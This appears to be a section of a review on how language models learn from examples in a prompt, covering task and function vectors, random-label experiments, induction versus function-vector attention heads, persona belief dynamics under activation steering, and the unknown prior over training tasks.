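In 2023, two groups looked inside language models for a signal that represents the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts that paired, for example, fruits with their colours. They ended each prompt with an unrelated query and an arrow, and saved the activation at the arrow in a middle layer. They then inserted this activation, which they called a task vector, into a prompt that contained only a new query and an arrow.

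Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, using a task vector in place of examples preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples. With neither, they reached only 10% to 20% of that accuracy. The vector also had a strong effect when it conflicted with the prompt: after examples of turning verbs into the past tense, a vector for "-ing" forms made the model produce the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

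In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced a similar signal to particular attention heads. They gave a model examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For each task, they added up the average outputs of the heads that raised this probability most to get a function vector. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, they used only 10 of the 448 heads.

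| Model and prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shuffled answers | 39% | 91% |
| GPT-J, no examples | 6% | 58% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled answers | 52% | 97% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8% | 84% |

These figures cover six tasks and include only the questions that each model could answer when given ten correct examples. Adding the vectors in late layers had little effect, which suggests that they trigger later computation instead of supplying the answer directly.

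Both experiments resemble the task vector swaps in Markov chain models and are good evidence that language models use such vectors. But a vector can carry statistics for inference as well as the identity of a stored task. Tasks such as naming a country's capital give the clearest sign of retrieval, because the examples don't include the country in the question, so the answer has to come from the weights.

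Later work casts doubt on the idea of a single clean signal. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, which would resemble the averaging in a task recognition head. Averaging over many prompts hides how single examples contribute, so *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts a separate function vector from each prompt. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that, in three small language models, some function-vector heads work against the others by cancelling part of the signal.

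### Replacing the labels

Other researchers changed the examples instead of the network. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples with randomly chosen labels. Across 26 datasets and six models of up to 175 billion parameters, performance mostly fell by only 0 to 5 points. Random labels should have ruined performance if the models learned the task from the pairing of inputs with labels.

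Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the settings tested, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The examples therefore seemed to help mainly by indicating the kind of text and labels involved, so that the model could recognise a task it had already learned.

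Two papers from 2023 showed that this finding was incomplete. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* measured the models' predicted probabilities and found that random labels made them significantly worse as the number of examples grew. This effect can be invisible in accuracy. If random labels lower the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still answers correctly, but its loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

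Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, compared random labels with abstract ones, such as 0 for a negative review and 1 for a positive one. They drew a new pairing of classes and symbols for every prompt, so the model had to learn it from the examples. With random labels, accuracy was above chance even in models with 350 million parameters, but it didn't improve much with larger models or more examples. With abstract labels, small models did poorly and large ones improved steadily with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as with ordinary labels.

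Learning new labels is a much weaker test than predicting a new Markov chain, so these two abilities may not correspond to retrieval and inference. With two classes, there are only two ways to assign the symbols 0 and 1, so the model has a single bit to learn, whereas a new ten-symbol chain has 90 free probabilities. A model could recognise that the task is sentiment analysis, use what it already knows, and learn only which symbol means "positive". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of recognition. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) gives the model more to learn by applying a substitution cipher to the inputs.

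### Which attention heads matter?

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two candidate mechanisms for learning from examples, induction and function vectors, in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction, using repeated random sequences, and for its contribution to function vectors. Then they replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of the heads with averages and tested the models on 19 language tasks with ten examples per prompt.

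In seven models, the top 2% of heads for induction and the top 2% for function vectors had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was only 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated, and the top function-vector heads were typically around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing induction heads in an experiment can therefore also remove heads that help carry function vectors.

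Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and vice versa, to separate the effects of the two. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy greatly, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

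They also repeated the ablations with Olsson and colleagues' measure. By this measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank in larger models. Much of the disagreement with earlier work therefore arose because researchers used the same term for two different abilities.

The importance of induction heads also depends on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested pretrained models on artificial token sequences, where they had no familiar task to recognise. Removing all the induction heads reduced performance to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and badly damaged it in a model with 3 billion, while removing as many other heads had little effect. This fits the pattern in small models, where induction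 heads are useful for sequences from unknown sources. It is also consistent with the results on language tasks, where the model can draw on what it already knows.

Comparing only attention heads also leaves out the feed-forward blocks. When *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the top induction head from small open models, copying became significantly worse in three of them, but the effect was weak in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer did similar or greater damage.

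Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the heads behind Pan and colleagues' two abilities. In models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, they picked out heads whose output pointed towards the set of possible labels, and heads whose output favoured the correct label over the others. The detailed results come from Llama 3 8B:

- Removing the top 3% of the first kind cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%.
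- Removing the top 3% of the second kind lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced the share of valid labels by only about 10%.

Part of this separation follows from how they chose the heads, since a head that points towards the labels should affect whether the model produces a label. A further test is more convincing because removing the second kind of head hardly mattered when they scrambled the letters in the example texts so that no usable pairing was left to learn.

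Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing the first kind, probably because the two groups overlap. However, these heads don't correspond neatly to the retrieval circuit in small models, because identifying "positive" and "negative" as the possible answers is very different from retrieving a stored transition matrix.

### From induction heads to function vectors during training

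The closest parallel to a change of strategy during training comes from seven models in Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

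One explanation is that induction helps some heads develop a better mechanism, which then replaces it during training. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, function-vector heads might combine induction with something else, so their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. This does not easily explain why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does so much harm. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation but call it a conjecture, and suggest testing it by removing induction heads during training.

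The order matches the Markov chain models, in which a layer first attends to matches and later averages over the whole prompt. But those small models lost their ability to handle new chains, whereas few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models kept rising, so the Pythia results show heads changing roles but don't show transience. Many of the test tasks rely on knowledge from training, however, so the average accuracy could hide a decline on unfamiliar tasks.

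### Belief in a persona

A trained model can also change its behaviour as a prompt gets longer. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 yes-or-no answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist, then measured the probability that its next answer would fit too. They also steered the model by adding a vector to its activations, calculated as the difference between its average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts.

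They describe the log-odds that the model adopts the persona as

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples and b reflects the model's initial reluctance. The other letters are fitted constants. Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the persona becomes more likely than not after 16 examples. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, this takes only 4 examples, and if it subtracts 2, it takes 36. A small change in steering can therefore greatly change the behaviour of a model near the crossover.

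The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities across five personas. It also predicted the crossover points, with a correlation of 0.97. These results are impressive for a formula with four fitted constants, but they describe averages over many prompts and a choice between two alternatives. Steering worked in only one or a few layers and within a limited range of strengths, and it had no clear effect on some other models.

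Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the model's prior and examples as evidence. The fit can't confirm their interpretation of steering, because a constant added to the log-odds could equally be a fixed amount of extra evidence. The formula has the same power law as Wurgaft and colleagues' account of training, but here N is the number of examples in a prompt. The formula describes a trained model choosing between two personas, much as a retrieval strategy chooses between two stored chains, rather than a change from retrieval to inference.

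Yan and colleagues used the same kind of persona data to study the model's activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas and expressed its layer 6 activation as a weighted sum of three task vectors. As statements accumulated, the weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95, and the other two weights fell almost to zero. A posterior would behave similarly, but nobody can calculate the correct posterior for these prompts, so we can't tell whether a weight of 0.80 after a given number of statements is too high or too low.

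They also tested 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on word tasks such as translation and antonyms. As the number of examples grew, activations moved towards the vector for the right task. The fit was best in the middle layers of every model except Gemma-3-4B. When the researchers changed a task's input or answer in an unnatural way, activations stayed nearly orthogonal to the directions for the familiar tasks.

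This looks like the separation Yan and colleagues found in their small transformers, but the convincing evidence there came from removing each set of directions. They describe their language-model results as observational and leave interventions to future work.

### Stored knowledge against the prompt

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) give more direct evidence that training conditions shift the balance in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*. They trained models with 20 to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of books, but varied the sequence length from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Accuracy on questions without supporting text rose until the sequences were about 2,048 tokens long, then fell. When they kept the sequences long but removed the useful long-range context, both the rise and the fall disappeared.

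They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each with eight documents. When more of these documents came from the question's subject, the models later did better with helpful documents, but they did worse without documents and were more easily misled by wrong ones. Informative documents also moved the learning pressure from the feed-forward blocks to the attention layers.

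That is what we would expect from the race in Nguyen and Reddy's small models, where one circuit's success leaves less error for the other to learn from. However, these models learn to take facts from documents instead of their weights, which doesn't require estimating an unknown rule. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) studies a task closer to rule estimation, in which the correct responses to several stimuli reverse from time to time. After fine-tuning on such sequences, models inferred the reversal, instead of relearning each response separately, in 76% of sessions, up from 16%.

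### What researchers can't calculate

Nobody has a list of the tasks a language model was trained on. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes this as a lack of both knowledge and control, because the tasks and their prior probabilities are only implicit in the training text. The boundaries between tasks are also unclear. Translating into French could count as one task, or legal and casual translation could count as two.

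Without a list of the training tasks, researchers can't write down the exact retrieval predictor or know whether a test task is new. An odd rule that a researcher invents may have appeared on a web page, and a new task may combine several familiar ones. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) considers agents with long assignments that may never have appeared as complete tasks in training. It suggests that a model can still carry them out as a series of familiar subtasks. Such a strategy mixes retrieval and inference.

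Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem of a missing prior by stating one in the prompt. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) asks models to work out a number from a description and a few noisy examples. It also tells them how precise and reliable the description is, which is enough information to calculate the best possible answer given the prompt. Six models used the stated precision and reliability mainly when they could reason before answering. This method tests whether a model can follow a stated prior, so it can't reveal the prior the model learned in training.

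Another test doesn't require assuming a prior. If the order of the observations doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor's predictions shouldn't drift on average when it samples observations from them. Suppose it gives heads a probability of 0.6 and then draws the next coin toss from that prediction. Its updated probability may be higher or lower, but it must average 0.6. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) notes that work from 2024 found violations of this rule in language models. These models therefore don't follow Bayes' rule exactly in such settings, whatever their training tasks were, although they may approximate it.

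A language model may also use several strategies on the same prompt. *LLMs can In-Context Learn Multiple Tasks in Superposition* (2024) reports that models can learn more than one task from a prompt at once. As in small models, a blend of outputs wouldn't show how many circuits produced it. With language models, researchers also don't know which formulas, or how many, to compare the blend with.
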